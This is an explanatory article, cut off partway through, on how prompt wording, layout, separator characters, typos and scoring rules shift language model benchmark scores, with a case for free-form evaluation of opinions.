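# Prompt-Format Sensitivity in Language Model Evaluation and the Case for Free-Form Evaluation

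## What a language model evaluation consists of

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models that their developers have trained further to give useful replies. To evaluate a model, a researcher gives it a set of questions, scores its answers and draws a conclusion from the scores. Some evaluations test knowledge and reasoning. Others test values and opinions, usually because the researcher worries about how a chatbot with millions of users might affect public debate.

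Prompt-format sensitivity is a change in a model's answers or scores when the wording or layout of the prompt changes but the meaning of the task does not. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, agreed with a statement condemning sex outside marriage when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". An evaluator can keep the fixed format and average over many versions of the prompt, or drop the format and let the model answer freely, in response to requests like those of real users. With either approach, it remains unclear whether a stable result predicts how the model behaves in use. Which approach helps depends on the step of the evaluation at which the sensitivity arises, so this section describes the steps first.

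### From a question to a prompt

An evaluation begins with a choice of questions. Questions that test knowledge usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. MMLU, a standard benchmark, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025, *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*). To test values, researchers mostly borrow instruments written for people. Röttger and colleagues mention international opinion surveys, voting advice websites and the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions that places the respondent on an economic and a social scale.

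The evaluator then inserts each question into a prompt template, a piece of fixed text, to make the prompt, which is the full text that the model receives. In Röttger and colleagues' experiments, the template had up to four parts: an opening question about the model's opinion, the proposition itself, a list of answer options, and an instruction to choose one of them. Because every question uses the same template, a quirk in it can affect the whole test.

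A template may also contain solved examples. This is called few-shot prompting: a few questions with their answers come before the real question, and the model can follow their pattern without further training. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Shifted and The Overlooked*, used this method to have OpenAI's GPT-4 label tens of thousands of chatbot conversations by topic and task. For each conversation, they added three labelled examples, drawn at random from a pool, to the instructions. Evaluators who use examples must also decide which ones to include, how many, and in what order, and any of these choices may affect the result.

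Next, the evaluator restricts the form of the answer or leaves it open. The table shows both options for an item from the Political Compass Test and for a science question used as an illustration in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025).

| Format | Factual question | Opinion question |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Heat, light, and sound are all different forms of what? Options: A) fuel, B) energy, C) matter, D) electricity | What is your opinion on this proposition: the rich are too highly taxed? Options: 1) strongly disagree, 2) disagree, 3) agree, 4) strongly agree |
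| Forced choice | The same text, then: "You have to pick one of the four options." | The same text, then: "You have to pick one of the four options." |
| Free-form | Heat, light, and sound are all different forms of what? | What is your opinion on this proposition: the rich are too highly taxed? |

Within each column, the subject stays the same and only the range of allowed answers changes. The extra sentence in the forced-choice prompt matters little for the factual question, because one option is correct and a model that can identify it has no reason to decline. For the opinion question, a forced choice excludes "it depends", a balanced discussion and a refusal, because the Political Compass Test has no neutral option. All three are reasonable replies to a question about tax. The free-form prompt allows them unless it tells the model to take a side, in which case the answer is still partly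 constrained.

Some questions cannot be converted from one format to another. A question that begins "Which of the following" makes no sense without its list. Raman and colleagues removed such questions, and those written as unfinished sentences, from a harder version of MMLU. This left 7,130 of 12,032 questions, though they think the filter also removed some that would have worked. A comparison between formats therefore covers only the questions that make sense in both.

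### From a response to a score

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as a function from a string of words to a probability distribution over the possible next tokens. A token is a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. To answer a prompt, the system picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random each pick is. At a temperature of zero, the system always picks the most probable token. In principle, the same prompt then gets the same answer every time, but a reworded prompt may still get a different one.

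A rule must then turn the response into a score, and evaluators rely on a few very different kinds of rule. Log-likelihood scoring does not require the model to write anything. The evaluator computes the probability that the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt and counts the most probable option as the answer. For a prompt *x* and an option made up of tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the quantity is

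log P(*a* | *x*) = log P(*a*₁ | *x*) + log P(*a*₂ | *x*, *a*₁) + … + log P(*a*ₙ | *x*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁).

Suppose a model gives the letter B a probability of 0.40 and the letters A, C and D 0.05 each. The recorded answer is B, although the remaining 0.45 is on tokens that are not options, such as the first word of a full sentence.

In answer extraction, the model writes a response, and fixed rules search the text for the answer. Raman and colleagues instructed models to put the final answer inside a box command, then extracted it with a search pattern. Röttger and colleagues used string matching to classify replies as valid if they named exactly one option and invalid if they opened with "I'm sorry".

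A large language model (LLM) judge is a second language model that reads the written answer and returns a grade or a label. For an opinion question, the label might be the reply's stance (for, against or neutral). A judge can handle phrasings that search patterns miss, but it can also be wrong, so evaluators usually check a sample of its judgments against human ones. Ouyang and colleagues had three graduate students review 100 of GPT-4's labels, and the students rated none of them incorrect.

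A benchmark's answer format does not determine its scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of articles that introduce benchmarks, reports that 46.4% of the articles used free responses for at least some items and 40.0% used multiple choice. It also reports that 81.3% scored at least partly by exact matching, while 17.1% used an LLM judge and 13.0% used human ratings. Published benchmarks therefore often allow open answers, but far fewer use scoring methods that can handle long and varied ones.

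### From a score to a claim

In the last step, someone draws a conclusion from the scores, and the conclusion nearly always goes beyond the test. For example, someone might see that a model chose the left-wing option on 40 of 62 items and conclude that it leans left, which is a prediction about its responses to other prompts, including ones nobody has tried.

Such a prediction requires both reliability and ecological validity, which are separate properties. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement under equivalent conditions gives the same result. Ecological validity is the degree to which behaviour in a test matches behaviour in the real setting the test is meant to inform. For example, someone might estimate the commute to a new job by timing the drive at three in the morning. Ten drives on ten nights might agree to within a minute, which would make the measurement highly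 reliable. It would still be a poor estimate of the trip at half past eight, and ten more nights of driving would not improve it. Similarly, averaging over prompt templates can make a test result more repeatable even if the test's format does not resemble ordinary use.

Benchmark authors often do not examine the second property. Of the articles reviewed in *Measuring what Matters*, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, meaning that the test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Only 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting.

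People's answers to survey questions also depend on wording. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser studied this in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis* (1977), using experiments that give random parts of a sample different versions of a question. In a well-known example from this field, fewer people say that the government should "forbid" a kind of speech than say that it should "not allow" it. So a researcher who gives a language model a questionnaire is using a tool whose results already varied with wording when people answered it.

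### Why multiple choice became standard

Balepur and colleagues trace the multiple-choice format to a reading test given in Kansas in 1914. The US Army tried it at scale in 1917 to assess recruits, and automatic scoring later removed the main burden, marking by hand. Language researchers first took over questions from human exams and then wrote their own. MCTest, an early example from 2013, paired 660 children's stories with four-option questions. Raman and colleagues attribute the appeal of such questions to their fixed set of labels, which avoids the ambiguity of free text and makes grading simple. Early evaluations usually scored each option separately. Once models could follow longer prompts, it became normal to show the question together with all its options, as on a human exam.

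Multiple-choice answers can be scored without a human reader, so a test with thousands of questions costs little to run. Two laboratories can score different models with the same answer key and compare the results, and the score expected from guessing is known in advance (25% with four options). Raman and colleagues add that the format has tended to yield difficult benchmarks whose scores track performance on practical tasks well enough, although they test whether this still holds for newer models.

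According to Balepur and colleagues, multiple choice made up 32% of the tasks in HELM (an academic evaluation suite), 71% of those in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% of those on the Open LLM Leaderboard (a public ranking). The last two figures are well above the 40.0% in *Measuring what Matters*, probably because that review counts every benchmark article equally, whereas developers and leaderboards repeatedly use a small number of well-known tests.

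### What people ask chatbots

Users seldom write prompts of this kind. Ouyang and colleagues analysed 94,145 samples from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to upload through a browser extension. Almost all the requests called for free-form text. The same study examined 2,911 research datasets, more than two-thirds of which were for question answering or text classification.

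The more precise claim that about 7% of the tasks in these logs resembled multiple choice needs some care. Raman and colleagues give the figure as 7.2% and credit Ouyang and colleagues, but it appears to originate with Balepur and colleagues, who estimated it from the 2023 data by adding 4.3% of "evaluation" requests to 2.9% of "comparison" requests. They were counting validation tasks, in which the model judges material it is given. In one of the evaluation requests that Ouyang and colleagues print, a user wants a résumé scored against a list of criteria, which has little in common with picking A, B, C or D. The estimate could also miss a student who pastes in an exam question, since that might fall under a different label. The figure is best read as a rough sign that requests to judge are rare next to requests to write, explain or advise.

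Newer data from OpenAI cover far more people. The company now has a language model classify a million consumer messages a month by topic, and in October it published figures up to September 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness) made up 28.1% of requests in September, writing 21.4%, images and other media 8.8%, and programming, mathematics and data analysis 4.6%. Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Data* that requests for information had about the same share as writing, roughly one in five. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) cautions that the sample probably understates business and technical use because it excludes company accounts and OpenAI's coding agent. The published categories describe what a message is about and what the user wants from it,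 but not whether it contained a list of options.

These figures slightly complicate the case against multiple choice. Many people ask chatbots factual questions, so a knowledge test can match real use in content even though real questions come without answer options. A test can also be informative without resembling the situation it is meant to predict. An eye chart does not look like a road, but it helps identify people who should not drive. This defence works for knowledge tests because a factual question has the same correct answer in a test and in real use. An opinion question has no correct answer, and a model's choice on a questionnaire could differ from what it writes when a user wants help with an essay on taxation.

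Value-laden requests are common enough for this to matter. Among the ShareGPT samples, 3.8% were discussions, including the question "Should we help local charities or overseas charities?", and another 3% sought advice. The share was higher in *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a chatbot on WhatsApp, where 31% of users' questions were non-factual and half of those sought personal advice. Chatterji and colleagues classified 49% of ChatGPT messages as asking for information or clarification, 40% as requesting some output and 11% as expressing views or feelings without seeking either. The expressive share seems higher in some countries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) collected 202,590 complete conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that expressive conversations had grown from a few percent to about a fifth or more in each country.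 Its participants were paid online workers who volunteered their histories, and it counted conversations rather than messages, so its percentages are not directly comparable with those of Chatterji and colleagues.

Anyone building a test from real requests also has to decide whose requests to use. Researchers outside AI companies mostly depend on public logs such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which come from freely accessible chatbot sites. *How2Everything* (2026) applied OpenAI's categories to both logs and found that their mix of requests differed systematically from ChatGPT's.

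## How wording and layout change test scores

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports an often-quoted gap of 76 percentage points in accuracy between two layouts of the same test. The researchers measured it on Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) released that year. They changed only punctuation, spacing, line breaks, capital letters and the style of list numbering, and kept the solved examples in the prompt and their order fixed.

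### A search through equivalent layouts

Sclar and colleagues defined a small grammar for the layout of a test question. A layout consists of fields, and each field has a descriptor (such as "Passage"), a separator (such as a colon and a space) and a slot for the text. Further characters join the fields. A list of options also has a numbering style, such as letters or Roman numerals, and a wrapper, such as round or square brackets. Two layouts are equivalent if they contain the same fields with the same descriptors, so they can differ only in details such as separators and numbering style. They took the permitted values for these details from layouts that people commonly write, and excluded unnatural combinations, such as a line break inside a field when the fields themselves share a line.

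Even this small grammar produces too many layouts to test each one on every question. The researchers' program, FormatSpread, therefore uses earlier results to choose which layout to test next. It keeps a probability distribution over each layout's possible accuracy, which narrows as results come in. In each round, it draws a random value from every distribution and tests the layout with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions. The program thus runs more tests on promising layouts and soon stops testing poor ones. It uses half of its tests to find the best layout and half to find the worst. The difference between their accuracies is the spread. In one setting, with 320 layouts and 2,500 questions, the program came within two points of the true spread using 5% of the tests that a full search would require.

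Sclar and colleagues ran the search on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 points across models and numbers of solved examples. The 76-point spread is a worst case, from the single task on which LLaMA-2-13B varied most. Because a spread is the maximum score minus the minimum, adding layouts can widen it but never narrow it, so two published spreads are comparable only if both searches covered similar numbers of layouts. With 320 layouts, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, while LLaMA-2-70B had a median of 17 and a maximum of 88.

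Removing the colons after the words "passage" and "answer" in a prompt raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% on a task that involved sorting short passages by the type of stereotype they contained. Guessing among the four labels would score about 25%, so the colons probably pushed the model towards labels that were rarely correct, rather than simply making it worse at the task. These scores came from log-likelihood scoring. When the researchers instead matched the text that the model wrote, a layout with colons scored 61% and one without scored 33%, so the direction of the effect depended on the scoring rule.

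A layout that does better on one model often does no better on another, so evaluators probably can't solve the problem by agreeing on one good layout. When one layout beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model in only 56% to 61% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A fixed layout can therefore favour one model over another. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one layout, a different layout put the other ahead by at least two points about 14% of the time. Sclar and colleagues acknowledge that this matters less to a developer who needs one layout that works in one product.

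### One character between the examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tested newer models and changed only the character that separates the solved examples in a few-shot prompt. They tried 30 separators, including commas, hashes and question marks. On MMLU, the gap between the best and the worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. By choosing the separator, they could put any of the models they compared in first place. The larger Llama model was not less sensitive. On a test of common-sense questions, the gap was 40 points for the 70-billion-parameter version and 29 for the 8-billion one.

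GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model, had the widest gap on MMLU, scoring 78.6% with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with "?". Its average over all the separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the worst score was about four standard deviations below the average. The 45.6-point gap reflects very low scores with one or a few separators, and picking a separator at random would usually have given a score much higher than 33.0%.

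Some of the loss also seems to have little to do with knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B gained 14.2 points on MMLU when the prompt named the character that separated the examples, which suggests that part of the problem was an unclear boundary between examples. Evaluators can fix this easily once they know about it, but published scores seldom show whether they did.

### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Both of these studies varied the template and left the question's own words alone. Users also misspell words and phrase things in their own way. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a project led from Meta, therefore changed the question text as well. They took six multiple-choice benchmarks, among them MMLU and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), and applied four kinds of change:

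- Word-level changes: typos, missing function words such as "of", stray spaces, and words split in two or run together.
- Padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the beginning and end of the text.
- Augmentation: an added persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing: a rewrite by GPT-4o with different words, different sentence structure or no set rule.

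A lower score would mean little if the changes had made the questions unanswerable. Romanou and colleagues counted a change as meaning-preserving if it kept the correct answer and all the information needed to find it. They used GPT-5 as an LLM judge to check the four riskiest changes (typos, missing function words, splits and merges) on 2,400 altered questions. Five failed, so 99.8% passed. One kind of failure was a split that broke up the phrase "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with the judge 94% of the time. About 98% of human ratings of the paraphrases were 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

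This check shows that a careful reader could still answer the questions, but it doesn't rule out that they became harder to read. The default typo setting gave every word a 50% chance of an error, which is much higher than the error rate in most people's typing.

The table shows the average number of percentage points that some of the models lost across the six benchmarks, with no solved examples in the prompt. The last column gives the loss from the most harmful of the three kinds of paraphrase. Negative numbers are gains.

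| Model | Unaltered score (%) | Typos | Quotation marks | Persona | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.3 | 21.6 | 14.8 | −1.8 |

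Typos lowered every model's scores, and larger models were affected almost as much as smaller ones. This result is the most clearly relevant to ordinary use because people do send misspelt messages, though usually not with an error in every second word.

Padding mostly hurt the open models, and the effect on them depended on the character used. Quotation marks halved Llama 3.1 8B's score, while line breaks lowered it by 3.3 points. The headline figure in *Brittlebench*, a loss of up to about 21%, appears to come from the quotation-mark result, which left the model at 21.9%, about the score expected from guessing or slightly less. The scoring program read only a letter inside a special tag, so the quotation marks may have led to more unreadable answers as well as more wrong ones. Hardly any users type five quotation marks before a question, so this result matters mainly to people who write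 templates.

Paraphrases barely affected any model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues caution that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made the questions easier by using more standard language, in which case the test understates the effect of human rewording.

GPT-5's results are harder to interpret than the others. The researchers ran it with minimal internal reasoning, as many evaluators do to save money, and describe its scores as a lower bound on what it can do. Its losses are also oddly uniform. Almost every change other than padding, typos and missing function words lowered its score by 3.6 to 5.7 points. That includes extra spaces around punctuation, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.2 points. The estimates are also very uncertain. For paraphrases, the 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points, so a few of the six benchmarks probably account for much of the loss.

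A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure makes the effect look larger than it is, because it counts any swap, even between two models that had nearly equal scores. Padding with line breaks or quotation marks changed the order most. The rank correlation with the original order (1 means identical) was 0.63 to 0.67 for these changes and about 0.9 for split words or spaces around punctuation.

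Scores also changed with wording on tasks that have no answer options. Romanou and colleagues tested HumanEval, which asks for working code, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On HumanEval, word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, because the model copied the broken words into its code, which then no longer ran. On GSM8K, padding cut the same model's score from 65.1% to 20.5%. Llama 3.3 70B lost only 4.5 points to padding on GSM8K, and augmentation raised its score by 11.8 points. Both tasks still have a single standard of correctness, but the model writes its own answer, so free-form evaluations can have some of the same problems.

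### How much of the variance comes from the prompt

An average loss can hide a good deal of movement, because a new wording may turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. Romanou and colleagues therefore also looked at individual questions. They recorded a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each incorrect one, for every combination of item and prompt, and split the total variance of these numbers into two parts:

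Var(*Y*) = Var over items (average over prompts) + average over items (Var over prompts).

The item part is large when a model gets some items right under every prompt and others wrong under every prompt. The prompt part is large when changing the prompt changes whether the model gets the same item right. Brittleness is the prompt part divided by the total.

| Item | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average | Variance over prompts |
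|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Score | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | |

Half of the sixteen entries are 1, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The item averages are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their variance is (0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.125. The variances in the last column average (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 = 0.125. Brittleness is therefore 0.125 / 0.25, or one half. All four prompts give a score of 50%, so the spread between the best and worst prompt is zero, even though the model's answers to items B and C depend entirely on the prompt. This dependence doesn't matter to someone who wants only the overall score, but it does matter for predicting the model's answer to item B.

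By this measure, the prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. The share can be large even when the prompt affects few answers. Suppose a model answers 96 of 100 items correctly under all four prompts and the other four items correctly under two prompts each. Its average score is 98%, and the total variance is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. The prompt part is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, so brittleness is 51%, about the same as for most of the open models. Romanou and colleagues give a similar reason for the high brittleness of MMLU and GPQA, where the prompt part exceeded half. They say many models now solve most of what they can solve on these benchmarks but still differ in their robustness to wording. A benchmark that is too hard for a model could also produce high brittleness, since guesses change easily with the prompt.

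Romanou and colleagues ran each version of each question only once. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, and with one run, any such randomness is counted as part of the prompt's effect. The reported shares are therefore upper bounds on the effect of wording. The researchers assume the randomness was small, since most generation was close to deterministic and they ran Claude Opus 4.5 at a temperature of zero.

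With ordinary settings, a model's answers can vary a lot from run to run. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight models the same 1,037 questions from past law-school admission tests, five times each. The six strongest models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the questions, while a small model with 7 billion parameters did so on only 35%. Comparing two prompts on that small model with one run each would show many changed answers even if the wording had no effect.

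The brittleness score also rises with harsher changes, so it can be used to compare models under the same changes but is not a fixed property of any model. It misses cases where a model moves from one wrong answer to another.

### Why models react to wording and layout

Training partly explains why wording and layout affect scores. A model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, and it can do this without learning that two layouts mean the same thing. Layout is informative in ordinary text, since a numbered list in capitals tends to come from a different kind of document than a casual question does. A typo also changes the input more than a human reader might expect, because a common word is usually one token, but its misspelt form may break into several unfamiliar pieces.

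Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tried to make this precise. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, the internal state. Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the internal states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let π be the probability that the model gives to a certain next token *y*. To a first approximation,

|log π(*y* | *h*₁) − log π(*y* | *h*₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(*y* | *h*₀)‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖.

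The left side is the change in the model's output. The right side is the output's sensitivity to the internal state, multiplied by the distance between the two states. If a model brought prompts with the same meaning together, that distance would shrink towards zero, and so would the change in output. Liu and Chu saw this clustering in an image classifier, which brought pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. In the language models, the distance grew from layer to layer. It was largest after typos, smaller after changes to spacing and punctuation, and smallest after paraphrases. This fits the results in *Brittlebench*, where typos caused much larger losses than paraphrases.

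An upper bound allows a large difference but does not cause one, so Liu and Chu also forced the two internal states to be equal at a chosen layer, and the sensitivity fell. This result supports their account, though equal states should make the outputs more similar under almost any theory.

They also asked what determines the logit, the raw score that a model gives to a possible next token. Using 12 templates and 500 questions from each dataset, they found that in nearly every model, the template explained more of the variation in this score than the question did. This does not mean that the template usually decides the answer, because a template that ends in "Answer:" may raise the scores of A, B, C and D together and leave their order unchanged. The models were also small (at most 4 billion parameters) and mostly old.

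A prompt's layout has measurable effects inside a model. Sclar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on LLaMA-2-7B's internal state just before the answer, and it identified with at least 98% accuracy which of ten layouts the prompt used. Su and colleagues studied attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier parts of the text. When the task was to look up words in a list, good separators increased the weight on the tokens that mattered for the answer.

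Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied 50 open models by masking words. They split a model's score for the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words. For two words, such as "green" and "hand" in "He is a green hand" (a beginner), the joint contribution is

*I* = *v*(both words) − *v*("green" only) − *v*("hand" only) + *v*(neither),

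where *v* is the log-odds of the correct answer when the model sees only those words. Larger combinations follow the same pattern of adding and subtracting, and all the contributions sum to the model's actual score. The researchers then made small changes to the template, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers", and compared the contributions before and after. When the model's answer changed, about half of the important contributions switched sign, and fewer than 7% stayed much the same. Most of them were also unstable when the answer did not change.

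Qin and colleagues interpret this as hidden unreliability. A more lenient reading is possible, because the answer depends on the sum, and many terms can change without pushing the sum across the threshold. Their sensitivity measure averages relative changes and ranges from 0 to 2. The 50 models scored from 1.27 (steadiest) to 1.75 (least steady), so by this standard they are all unstable and their scores differ only modestly.

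In Qin and colleagues' comparisons, four things were associated with lower sensitivity: instruction fine-tuning, more parameters, solved examples in the prompt, and a dense architecture, which uses every parameter for every input, unlike a mixture of experts, which uses only some. Su and colleagues found no benefit from size, but they measured the worst loss of accuracy over 30 separators, while Qin and colleagues measured shifts in internal contributions after mild template edits. A larger model could be steadier on average and still fail badly with one particular character. Solved examples don't always help either. In *Brittlebench*, adding them increased the loss caused by quotation marks in Qwen3 8B from 16.5 to 27.3 points.

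### Reasoning models

Most of the models with large swings in score answer immediately or nearly so. Scores seem to vary less for the many current models that first write out a long chain of reasoning. In the main experiment, Ku gave eight such models three prompts: a plain request for the answer, an expert LSAT instructor persona with a prescribed method for eliminating options, and an instruction to reply with a single letter and nothing else. On the 1,037 questions, none of the six strongest models' scores varied by more than 0.8 points across the prompts. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%.

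Scores this close to 100% have little room to move, so their steadiness may partly reflect an easy test. QwQ-32B's result is more informative because its score, about 93%, had more room to rise or fall and still moved by only 0.1 points. The two small models scored between 57% and 63%, and their scores moved by at most 1.5 points, even though many of their individual answers changed. When Ku reordered the answer options, the 7-billion-parameter model got 150 questions right only in the original order and 158 right only in the new one, so its score hardly changed. Most of these changes are probably random, since the same model often gave different answers to identical prompts.

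Ku's smaller test, with 77 questions, shows how easily a chance difference can look like prompt sensitivity. One of the small models scored 53% with the plain prompt and 70% with the single-letter prompt, a difference that passed a conventional significance test. The difference disappeared on the 1,037 questions.

There is little evidence that the reasoning itself causes the stability. Ku switched reasoning off in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and found that accuracy on the larger set fell by 3.4 and 2.5 points, but did not test whether the models also became more sensitive to the prompt. In a more direct test, Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 answer with and without written reasoning, on clean questions and on questions with typos, missing words or stray spaces. The damaged text lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points without reasoning and 2.4 points with it. Reasoning raised accuracy overall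 but removed only about a sixth of the loss.

The kind of change made to the prompt may explain more. Ku's prompts were all clean, well-written English, and Claude Opus 4.5 also lost almost nothing to clean paraphrases in *Brittlebench*. Its larger losses came from damaged text, which Ku did not test. GPT-5 is the exception. With minimal reasoning, it lost 5.7 points to paraphrases in *Brittlebench*, but with reasoning on, its score varied by only 0.2 points across Ku's prompts. Reasoning might explain that difference, but the questions, prompt changes and scoring also differed.

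In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) tested a range of newer OpenAI and Anthropic models, including Claude Fable. They asked 20 short factual questions in three framings, for example neutrally, with a promised reward or with a threatened punishment. The models wrote free-form answers, and the leading ones scored extremely well. In a larger experiment, the researchers asked 175 questions 20 times each with the same wording, and an LLM judge sorted the answers into groups that contradicted one another. The leading models gave on average the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means perfect agreement. Versions of GPT-4.1 further trained on narrow material, such as insecure computer code, contradicted themselves much more often, so a model that is consistent at release may become less consistent after fine-tuning.

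Graham and colleagues designed their method to flag only glaring contradictions, not shifts in emphasis or confidence between two framings, and they say it does not prove that the leading models are coherent. They also chose questions that either had a clear-cut answer or involved high stakes, to exclude cases where a model has no real preference. The LSAT and *Brittlebench* questions likewise have correct answers, and as models improve, their responses to different prompts can converge on those answers. A question about whether the rich pay too much tax has no such answer, so strong models' consistency on factual tests is weak evidence that they will be equally consistent on opinion questions.

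## How the scoring rule can create instability

In Sclar and colleagues' tests, the scoring rule determined whether colons helped or hurt LLaMA-2-7B. A scoring rule can even make a steady model look unstable, as a short formula shows. Suppose a model is right on a share *a* of the questions. The scoring rule recognises a share *r* of the right answers and wrongly accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones. The recorded score is

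score = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *f*.

Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time under every template, and the scoring rule never accepts a wrong answer. If the rule accepts 98% of correct answers under one template and 60% under another, the model scores 88% and 54%. The scores differ by 34 points even though the model is equally accurate under both templates.

### The first token and the written answer

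Log-likelihood scoring of a multiple-choice question usually compares the probabilities of the option letters as the next token. This suits a model that only continues text, but a chatbot often begins its reply with something else. Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.85 as the first token of its reply, C 0.06 and A 0.04. The rule records C, but the model then writes "Sure! The answer is A." If A is correct, the rule has marked a correct answer wrong. Because the letters share only a small part of the probability, a slight change in the template could also reorder them without changing what the model writes.

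Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often a model's first-token choice differs from its written answer. They tested six early chat models on 414 survey questions about public issues and on MMLU. To identify the written answers, they trained a classifier on hand-labelled replies, because string matching got only 55% of the survey replies right. On the survey questions, the two answers differed in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model. In many of these cases, the model declined to give an opinion but first-token scoring recorded one. On MMLU, the same model's answers differed 51.4% of the time, and it scored 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by written answer.

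The format of the instructions could also bias the first token towards a particular letter. When Wang and colleagues included a dummy example ending in "Answer: C", first-token scoring recorded C for about 85% of the largest Llama 2 model's survey answers. The model's written answers were spread more evenly.

In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested whether reading the written answer also makes results steadier. They added typos, swapped words and reordered the options, then computed the entropy of each model's answers. An entropy of 0 means the same answer every time, and 1 means an even split between two answers.

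| Model | First token and text differ on MMLU | Entropy after typos: first token / text | Entropy after reordering: first token / text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.87 / 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 0.63 / 0.40 | 1.04 / 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.53 / 0.33 | 0.96 / 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 0.32 / 0.34 | 0.52 / 0.52 |

Scoring the written answer instead of the first token helped the three models whose first token was often misleading, but not Mistral, whose first token usually matched its written answer. The written answers still varied, so the scoring rule explains only part of the instability.

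### Rules that miss a correct answer

When a model writes out its answer, the evaluator has to find that answer in the text. The usual extraction code for MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU, searches for "answer is" followed by a letter. *ABCD* (2026) lists this pattern and a fallback that looks for "Answer:" and a letter. Suppose a model correctly writes, "These are all forms of energy, so I'd pick the second option." Neither pattern matches, so the evaluator records no answer. Responses will mostly match if the template specifies "The answer is B" but not if it specifies "Your choice: B." Switching between these templates then changes *r* in the formula but not *a*.

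Scoring can go wrong in more ways when the model has no options to choose from. *TinyV* (2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects "f(x)=2x" because the answer key has "f(x) = 2 x". *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a widely shared script for a multilingual mathematics test that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. A German answer of "1.000", meaning one thousand, would become 1.

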